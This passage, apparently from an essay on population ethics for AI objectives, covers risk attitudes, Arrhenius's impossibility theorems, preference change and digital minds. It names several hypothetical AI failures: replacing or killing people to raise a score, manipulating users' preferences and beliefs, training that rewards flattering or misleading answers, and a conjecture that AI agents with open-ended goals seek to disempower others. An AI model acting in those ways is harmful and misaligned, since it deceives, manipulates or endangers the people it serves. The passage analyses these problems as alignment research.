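| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | – | 4 | 2 |

Each plan is better than the next for two of the three people, and the third exists under only one of the two. But plan 6 is better than plan 1 for Leo and Max, so the comparisons form a cycle. Sakamoto proves that such cycles can occur with any number of possible people, even if all but one must gain at every step. Golosov and colleagues prove in a supplement to their article that A-efficient plans nonetheless exist except in special cases. An AI could find such a plan, but couldn't rely on a series of these improvements to reach one.

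Sakamoto also objects to P-efficiency. Nobody can ask future people how they compare their lives with never existing, so an economist has to guess, and the guess works like a critical level. The criterion also favours replacing rich people who wish they had never been born with poor people who are glad to be alive. If everyone who might exist would want to, the criterion gives very little guidance on how many people there should be, since any reduction leaves out somebody who would want to exist.

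These concepts are still useful for narrower questions. In one example from the slides, a parent would like a child who eats well, but has no child because the parent knows the child would spend everything on drugs. If existing with enough food is better for the child than not existing, both would prefer that the child exist and stay off drugs. An unborn child can't promise anything, so they can't make that deal. In another example, a tax on polluting goods makes each person pollute less but doesn't correct for the extra pollution that comes with extra people, so efficiency requires a tax on having children too.

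### Other people's attitudes to risk

So far, everyone has maximized expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people may reasonably give more weight to the worst outcomes. In her theory, a person starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r(p) of its probability p instead of by p itself. If r(p) = p², an even chance of gaining 10 is worth 2.5 instead of 5.

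Buchak argues that someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk or, if they don't know it, the most cautious reasonable attitude. Nobody knows the attitudes of future people, so she concludes that policies mainly affecting them should be very cautious. Richard Pettigrew argues that a rule of this kind could lead believers in the total view towards voluntary human extinction, since survival carries a risk of terrible futures.

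Mogensen thinks that respect for people's attitudes doesn't lead to that conclusion, because it requires evaluating a gamble for each person before adding up the results. In his example, a draw from a hundred tickets decides what Afryea and Beom-seok win. Both use r(p) = p². In the table, winning $1 million has a utility of 1 and winning $5 million has a utility of 2. These utilities are invented, but they fit his example.

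| Ticket | Gamble E: Afryea | Gamble E: Beom-seok | Gamble F: Afryea | Gamble F: Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 90–99 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the person | 0.990 | 0.012 | 1 | 0.020 |

Both people prefer F. But the total is the same under E and F whichever ticket comes up, so an AI that adds before applying r is indifferent between them. If it picks E, it has hardly respected their attitudes to risk.

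Pettigrew replied that people are entitled to a say in which function r the decision-maker uses, not in the choice itself. Mogensen answered that E and F tie for every r, so the function that Afryea and Beom-seok share doesn't explain to them why the AI chose E.

An AI can evaluate a gamble for each person only if that person exists whatever the outcome. If Beom-seok will exist only if certain tickets come up, his utility for the other tickets is undefined, and so is the gamble's value to him. This matters less under expected utility theory, because the sum of people's expected utilities equals the expected total utility for a fixed population, and the expected total is still defined when the population varies. Under Buchak's theory, adding up the gamble's value to each person can give a different result from evaluating the gamble by total utility. Only the second method works when the population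 varies, and it ignores people's own attitudes to risk.

One could evaluate each person's prospects assuming that a particular population exists, and then apply r across the possible populations. Mogensen reports a counterexample by Timothy Luke Williamson with three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | – |

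Each state has a different population, and the totals are 4, 10 and 10. The gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.67. Now suppose Csaba also exists in state 3, with a life worth 1. States 2 and 3 then have the same population, so the rule treats them as a single gamble for those three people. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10, which is worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1, which is worth 0.25. These add up to 5.25, so the rule values the whole gamble at 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25, or about 4.56, which is much less than before the good life was added.

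The AI could also count only people who are certain to exist, but then attitudes to risk would hardly matter for the distant future. Or it could give people who don't exist a utility of 0. The calculation then works, but Mogensen doesn't find it credible that people who don't exist have a level of welfare. He knows of no rule that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies. An AI could use expected utility for everyone, but that would override the caution of living people who can object.

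### Impossibility theorems

It might seem that a cleverer formula would avoid all these costs. Arrhenius proved a series of theorems that rule out many such formulas. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, summarises one from 2000. Anyone who ranks all possible populations must accept at least one of these:

- the repugnant conclusion;
- the sadistic conclusion;
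- of two equally large populations, the one with less total happiness and more inequality can be better;
- a population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier;
- it can be bad to add a group of people, yet better to add a larger and worse-off group instead;
- no number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's fall from slightly above zero to slightly below it.

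A simpler theorem of his uses four conditions, and we can follow the proof with numbers. Take a hundred people at 100.

Suppose we raise the welfare of everyone in a population to 101 and add a large group of people at 1. One condition implies that the resulting population is no worse, because the existing people are better off and the added lives are worth living.

The next step puts everyone at 2. A condition about inequality implies that this is at least as good as the previous step if the added group is large enough. On the total view, 9,900 added people would be enough, because both populations then have a total of 20,000.

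The next step raises everyone from 2 to 3. By a third condition this is better, since the population is the same size and just as equal, and everyone gains. So it is better to have ten thousand people at 3 than a hundred people at 100.

The last condition is that some very happy population is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If the hundred people at 100 are that happy population, we have a contradiction. A different happy population would lead to the same contradiction with different numbers.

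Supporters of the total view reject the last condition. The average view, positive critical levels and antifrustrationism conflict with the first condition, because they imply that adding lives worth living can make things worse. On a critical-range view, the enlarged population is neither worse than the original nor at least as good, so the first step of the argument fails.

*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) is part of a continuing search for rankings that avoid those two conclusions. Any ranking that does so must accept another item on Arrhenius's list of six. In 2021, more than two dozen philosophers and economists argued in a joint statement that a theory of population can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. If they are right, the theorems are less alarming, because an adequate theory doesn't have to meet the condition of avoiding the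 repugnant conclusion.

### Objectives that leave room for doubt

Eckersley draws a different lesson for AI. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build a machine that simply violates one of the conditions, because each has strong intuitive support and people don't agree on which to give up. He argues that an AI whose decisions can greatly affect people's lives shouldn't have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. His examples include autonomous weapons and systems that allocate doctors' time.

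Training an AI on human judgements doesn't avoid the problem. If people endorse every step of the proof when shown them one at a time, any single score fitted to their answers must contradict at least one of those answers. Mixing several theories doesn't avoid it either. Suppose the objective is the total plus eight billion times the average. The two parts are equal with eight billion people, but with eight trillion the average adds only a thousandth as much as the total, so the mixture in effect becomes the total view.

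He suggests two kinds of doubt. In one, the AI's ranking is incomplete, so it regards some pairs of populations as incomparable. It must leave at least two comparisons in the proof open. If it accepts the first three steps, those steps imply that the ten thousand people at 3 are better than the hundred at 100, so it can't treat those two populations as incomparable.

In the other, the AI assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one step of the circle, so the steps' probabilities of being violated must add up to at least 1. If there are n steps, at least one of them has a probability of 1/n or more. The proof above has four comparisons, so the AI must give at least one intuitive principle a 25 per cent or greater chance of being wrong.

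An AI with such doubts still has to decide what to do. Eckersley considers having it do nothing, ask people, choose at random, or look for a clearly better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. In the settlement, waiting also affects who will exist, because the adults will eventually be too old to have children.

An incomplete ranking can also lead the AI to a bad result in stages. Suppose again that critical levels range from 0 to 5, and that the AI plans for the farmer to live alone at 10. It may switch to a plan with the farmer at 9 and a child at 3, since the two plans are incomparable. Before the child is conceived, it may switch again, to the farmer alone at 9, which is incomparable with the second plan. The farmer is now worse off than under the first plan, and no one has benefited. The AI could avoid this by remembering every plan it has rejected and never choosing anything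 worse than one of them, but then its choices would depend on its history.

Sakamoto objects that incomplete rankings may leave too much undecided. If a planner can't compare utilities between people, treats everyone alike and avoids circular rankings, a difference in whether one person exists can block a change that benefits everybody else. Eckersley's proposal is more useful for an AI that can make some interpersonal comparisons and is unsure only about population size.

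Probabilities give more guidance, but if the AI multiplies each theory's score by the theory's probability and maximises the total, it has a complete ranking again, and Arrhenius's theorems apply to that ranking. One alternative Eckersley suggests is that the AI act only when one option is sufficiently more likely to be best than the next, and otherwise ask for supervision. This avoids a fixed ranking, but the designer has to choose how large that margin must be.

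Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. The second is doubtful because control over land and machinery is useful for nearly any objective, so an AI that doesn't know which objective is right might want that control to keep its options open.

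*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) uses Eckersley's argument as part of a broader case that people can't fully control advanced AI. The theorems alone don't support that conclusion. They limit which rankings of populations are consistent with our intuitions, so even people who controlled an AI perfectly would have to decide which intuition to give up.

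## When the decision-maker can shape who exists and what they want

An AI that controls births can choose what kind of people there will be as well as how many. Alex Mennen thought this made it dangerous to count the preferences of everyone who will ever live, because the AI could replace humans with beings who are easier to satisfy.

### One hundred people or a thousand minds

Suppose a hundred people live in the settlement, and each gets a lifetime score of 0.6, where 0 means none of a person's preferences are satisfied and 1 means all of them are. The same resources could support a thousand digital minds at 1.0 each. If the AI replaces the hundred people with these minds, each person gets 0.

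| Rule | Keep the people | Replace them | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 60 | 1,000 | Replace |
| Average over everyone who ever lives | 0.6 | 0.91 | Replace |
| Total above a critical level of 0.5 | 10 | 450 | Replace |
| Total above a critical level of 0.95 | −35 | −45 | Keep |
| Total for the original hundred | 60 | 0 | Keep |
| Total frustration (lower is better) | 40 | 100 | Keep |

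Averaging doesn't help much, since 151 fully satisfied minds would raise the average above 0.6. Replacement adds 940 to the total and a thousand to the number of lives, so only a critical level above 0.94 prevents it. But at such a level, the original people's lives also count as losses.

The people at 0.6 are safe if the AI minimises frustration, because killing them would frustrate everything they want. But suppose they die naturally and the AI chooses who comes next. Another hundred people like them would add 40 units of frustration, while a thousand satisfied minds or an empty settlement would add none. With a critical level of 0.95, the minds score 50, the hundred people score −35 and an empty settlement scores 0. If only the original hundred people's preferences count, the choice depends on what they wanted to happen after their deaths. None of these rules favours creating more people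 like them for the new people's own sake.

Much of the horror of the example comes from the killing. A supporter of the total view could say that it would be good if happier beings succeeded us, and that we resist the idea out of loyalty to our own kind. This is a fair reply if the new minds have rich lives, but a score of 1 doesn't guarantee that. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that designers could give a digital mind the single preference that at least fourteen stars exist, and it would be fully satisfied for as long as it ran.

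A designer could refuse to count preferences as silly as that, which would make the replacements more like us but might not greatly increase the resources they need. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could also want knowledge, achievement and friendship, and get them in virtual reality using few resources.

niplav (2023) raises a similar problem about people. Suppose parents could select embryos that would grow into adults who are very glad to have been born. If the preferences of possible people count, we should create as many such adults as we can. But being glad to exist is different from enjoying life, and people selected for the first might not be much happier than we are.

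### Changing what living people want

The AI can also raise the total without adding people, by changing what existing people want. Suppose each of the hundred people wants ten sacks of grain and gets six. If the AI persuades them all to want only six, each person's satisfaction rises from 0.6 to 1 and the total rises from 60 to 100, although nobody has any more grain.

A critical level can't prevent this, because the same people exist either way. Minimising frustration protected them from replacement, but here it gives the AI a reason to change them, since changing their preferences cuts their frustration from 40 to 0. Counting only the original hundred people doesn't help either, unless the AI must also keep counting their original preferences.

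Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. In the standard model, an AI takes an action a in a state s, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function scores the step. In their extension, the person also has a cognitive state θ (theta), which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function:

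R_θ(s, a, s′)

So the same step can have several scores, and the designer must decide which of them count.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He now rates each exposure at −100, but would rate it at 100 once he became a believer. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the AI has three chances to act.

| Whose ratings count | Expose Bob three times | Do nothing |
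|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues compare many recommender systems to an AI that uses Bob's ratings at each moment, because these systems try to maximise clicks over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is more like using his ratings at the end, since people judge an answer after reading it. Training can therefore reward answers that flatter or mislead people into liking them.

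Bob's original ratings protect him here, but if he were already a believer when the AI started, they would lead the AI to keep him one and to convert him back if he lost his faith by chance. This is the same kind of lock-in that critics feared from Mennen's fixed objective, except that it happens within one life.

Using a person's original preferences doesn't even stop the AI from changing those preferences. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. An AI that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he is.

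Carroll and colleagues consider five further objectives.

| Objective | What the AI does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Uses the preferences the person would have had at each moment without the AI | Can't help people improve on how they would have changed anyway, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time | Uses current preferences, but must let them develop as they would have without the AI | May be able to do little or nothing |
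| Myopic | Considers only the next step | Is less capable, and some manipulation pays off at once |
| Privileged | Uses one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
| ParetoUD | Acts only in ways that every set of preferences the person could come to have rates at least as highly as doing nothing | May be able to do nothing |

Shortening the AI's planning horizon has mixed effects. Exposing Bob yields no net gain over two steps, because −100 and 100 cancel out, but yields one over three. However, an AI with a longer horizon would avoid clickbait, which gets a click immediately but loses the user's trust later.

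ParetoUD resembles a bargain among the people Bob might become. The disagreement point is doing nothing, and each possible Bob can veto anything he considers worse than that. Like the Nash bargaining solution, ParetoUD doesn't require comparing one possible Bob's gains with another's. But a possible Bob with a strange preference can block help that Bob wants now, even though Bob might never have that preference.

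No formula that uses only the scores can solve the whole problem. Scores of −100 and 100 could also describe a treatment that a patient dreads and is later glad to have had, and most people would want an AI to treat that case differently. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either limit the AI to help that is clearly good, so that it often does nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. They conclude this even though they assume that the AI knows exactly what people want and how it will change them.

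### Which changes to respect

Later work has mostly tried to say which changes in preferences are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider having the AI follow what a person would want if they were better informed or had thought longer. This works when people change their minds because they learn something, but not when their values drift, when they deliberately take up a new way of life, or when they stop wanting what an oppressive society won't let them have. In these cases, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

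The AI could instead treat a person as a series of selves and add up their preferences, but somebody would have to set weights for past, present and future selves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a person is more than a collection of moments, and would rather have the AI follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people who gave different answers when researchers repeated questions about who should get a kidney. If someone's later answers reflect more thought, an AI should probably follow them. If the person is still making up their mind, the AI should ask more questions. The answers alone don't show which is happening, so the designer needs to know why the answers changed.

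Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that ParetoUD would too often recommend doing nothing. They regard influence as unavoidable, and cite an experiment in which changing what 689,003 Facebook users saw affected the emotions they expressed. They propose that an AI maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. If D measures that conflict at each time t, the AI must keep

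D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

below a fixed tolerance, where γ (gamma) is at most 1 and can make later conflict count for less.

Another limit is on how much the person regrets what happened, judged by the preferences they end up with. On its own, this limit would allow the AI to convert Bob, because the converted Bob has no regrets. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to restrict how far an AI may shift people's preferences and beliefs. That would help Bob, but a designer using their framework still has to decide how to measure a shift and how large a shift is too large.

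### Copies and very efficient minds

Digital minds make this harder because their owners, or the minds themselves, can copy them in moments. In the settlement's table of utilities, doubling the farmer's numbers made "none" win instead of "many". If the farmer were a digital mind, making one exact copy would have the same effect, and nobody would have to approve the copy.

niplav describes a preference that copies itself, a wish for there to be as many instances as possible of that very wish. If an AI counts preferences as they appear, it gives the wish more weight each time it grants it. One eccentric could eventually outweigh everyone else.

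Copying is only one way in which digital minds might gain more from resources than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being. They give several reasons to expect such beings:

- they may need far less energy than a human body does;
- they could run thousands of times faster, and so live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year;
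- their designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasure;
- they might feel pleasures as intense as the worst human pains.

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a similar being, the *utility monster*. It gains so much from every sacrifice that the theory seems to require us to give it everything, including our lives. Shulman and Bostrom add the argument that engineers might build one, by any of several routes.

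The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the paper blurs the difference between one mind that outweighs a human and many minds that do so together. The difference matters because the two cases need different remedies. Range normalisation puts every mind's preferences on an equal scale, which stops a single mind from dominating through especially strong preferences but doesn't stop a thousand copies from dominating together. A ban on copying would prevent the thousand copies, but a single mind with especially strong preferences could still dominate.

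Shulman and Bostrom point out that equal scales also have problems. Such scales might give a thermostat, if it has preferences at all, the same say as a complex mind. They also give a powerful party no more weight than a powerless one, so the powerful party may refuse to cooperate. Weights based on bargaining would solve the cooperation problem, but Shulman and Bostrom think such weights come dangerously close to "might makes right" and give no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable.

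Even someone who rejects utilitarianism faces this problem. Suppose the settlement divides 1,000 sacks of grain equally among everyone. A hundred humans would get ten sacks each. If 900 digital minds arrive with an equal claim, everyone gets one sack's worth, which may be plenty for a digital mind but too little for a human to live on. Dividing the grain by need could be worse for the humans, because the resources that feed a human for a day might sustain a digital mind for a year. In a democracy, the digital minds could also outvote the humans on whether to change the rules.

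Digital minds could themselves be replaced. Someone who deletes a digital mind can immediately run the newest model on the same hardware, without waiting for it to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom expect there to be economic pressure to do this often. An AI that maximises total satisfaction would have a reason to approve of these replacements, even if each mind wanted to go on living.

### A fixed list

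Mennen's current-population utilitarianism keeps the objective from changing when people are replaced or copied after the launch. If it also fixes the original preferences, changing what people want doesn't raise the score unless the change helps bring about something they originally wanted, as it did for Derek. It still aggregates the preferences of the people on the list, but it gives up any direct concern for everyone else, including minds who can suffer, and doesn't let the people on the list change their minds in ways they didn't foresee.

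A fixed list also needs a cutoff date. If the designers announce the date in advance, a digital mind could make a million copies of itself the day before. Even if only one digital mind is on the list, running it faster could give it thousands of years of extra life for resources that would support a few humans. Since this benefits somebody who already exists, excluding new people doesn't prevent that mind from taking nearly all the resources.

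A designer could fix the list of people but let their preferences change. The AI would then have to choose among Carroll and colleagues' objectives for each person, and that choice could affect the outcome as much as the list does.

### Shares instead of heads

Suppose instead that each person gets a fixed share of the total weight and has to divide it with any copies they make. If the farmer makes one copy, each has half the farmer's weight, and "many" wins again. Shulman and Bostrom think that human societies would adopt a rule like this for votes if people could clone themselves. But if the copies later diverge, and one becomes a doctor and the other a poet, it is hard to explain why each should count for half as much as the builder.

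Giving people a fixed share of the weight doesn't protect them from super-beneficiaries. Suppose humans and digital minds each have half the weight, and a unit of energy adds 1 to a human's utility or 1,000 to a digital mind's. After weighting, the AI compares 0.5 with 500 and gives all the energy to the digital minds. To protect the humans, the designer has to fix their share of the energy.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources. Humans could get everything, super-beneficiaries could get everything, or humans could get 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries the rest. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would consider the third option about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Ordinary humans might consider it more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth that even a tiny share would make humans very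 rich. The third option is the most promising compromise in this debate, but it depends on that growth. In a settlement with only 1,000 sacks of grain, humans would get a tenth of a sack between them.

A formula can produce a similar split. On a view called group prioritarianism, the AI adds up well-being within each group and gives priority to the group with less. It could do this by adding the square roots of the groups' totals. If digital minds gain 10,000 times as much from each unit and humans get a fraction x of the resources, the AI maximises

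√x + √(10,000(1 − x))

At the maximum, 1 − x = 10,000x, so humans get about 0.01 per cent. If the AI adds logarithms instead of square roots, each group gets half, no matter how efficient the minds are.

As with the trustees for future people, adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, so the formula that gives humans half is also the Nash bargaining solution for two groups that would have nothing without a deal. Somebody again has to decide who the parties are. If the digital minds are split into two groups, each of the three groups gets a third, although nobody's needs have changed.

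Fixed shares of resources are further from aggregation, because humans keep their share even when others would gain more from it. Shulman and Bostrom defend their compromise partly as insurance against moral error and partly as a way to avoid conflict. Both reasons could support the same 0.01 per cent share for humans, but the second makes it a negotiated entitlement, which humans might lose if they could no longer cause trouble.

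### Rights and limits

A large enough gain from replacing people would outweigh any finite penalty the AI assigns to killing. If each killing counts as −10, replacing the hundred people scores 1,000 − 1,000 = 0, and the AI keeps them because they score 60. But if the same resources could support 2,000 minds, replacement scores 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, and the AI kills the hundred people.

A right instead removes killing from the options before the AI adds anything up. This protects people without assigning a value to their lives, but it gives up the unlimited trade-offs that expected utility allows. Nearly every plan carries some small risk to somebody's life, so the designer also has to decide how much risk violates the right.

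Rights give less protection than they may seem to. A right to life wouldn't stop the AI from letting the hundred people die naturally and replacing them with digital minds. A right to keep one's property wouldn't guarantee humans an income, or a say in public decisions, once digital minds had a stronger claim to both.

If people can't give up their rights, the AI may have to refuse an exchange that everyone wants, which violates the Pareto principle. If they can, their rights become the point from which they bargain, much like the protected starting point in Gauthier's theory or in the first stage of Kosoy's bargain. The AI can still add up preferences to choose among the remaining options, but people keep what their rights give them even when overriding those rights would raise the total.

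Society could also limit the creation of new minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would probably then require parents to prove they could support their children, or give out a limited number of permits. If we would accept such rules for ourselves, we can apply them to digital minds without treating them as inferior. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

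Such limits restrict a freedom that many people value, and they may prevent many happy lives. They also don't determine how to treat a mind that somebody creates illegally. Once that mind exists, a person-affecting view gives no reason to ignore it.

Limits on changing people's preferences have a similar drawback, since they can prevent education and therapy as well as manipulation. A monthly limit lets many small changes add up to a large one, while a limit on total change since the launch stops people from using the AI to develop far beyond what they were then. Measuring change against what people would have become without the AI would avoid both problems, but that is hard to work out when the AI controls all the land and stores, because even leaving the stores locked would change people's lives.

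Unlike rules about weights, limits don't change the objective, so an AI that would score higher by creating satisfied minds still has a reason to persuade people to relax the limits. If the limits are part of a settlement between humans and digital minds, then, like a treaty, they last only while both sides keep to them.

### Designing minds that agree

Shulman and Bostrom think a good compromise would be harder to maintain than to describe, because digital minds might come to outnumber and outthink the humans it protects. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the compromise and will design their successors to want the same.

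Many people would object to engineering a child's preferences before birth so that the child will accept its parents' privileges. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between this and designing a digital mind's preferences. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes alone. An engineered child might also have buried desires that conflict with the ones its parents chose, while a designer might be able to avoid such conflicts in a digital mind.

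These are good reasons to think that such a mind could live well, and they may be enough to justify creating it, but they don't show that the mind's agreement makes the terms fair. Its designers could have made it equally content with 0.01 per cent of the resources, leaving the rest to humans, so the division needs a justification that doesn't depend on what the mind was designed to want.
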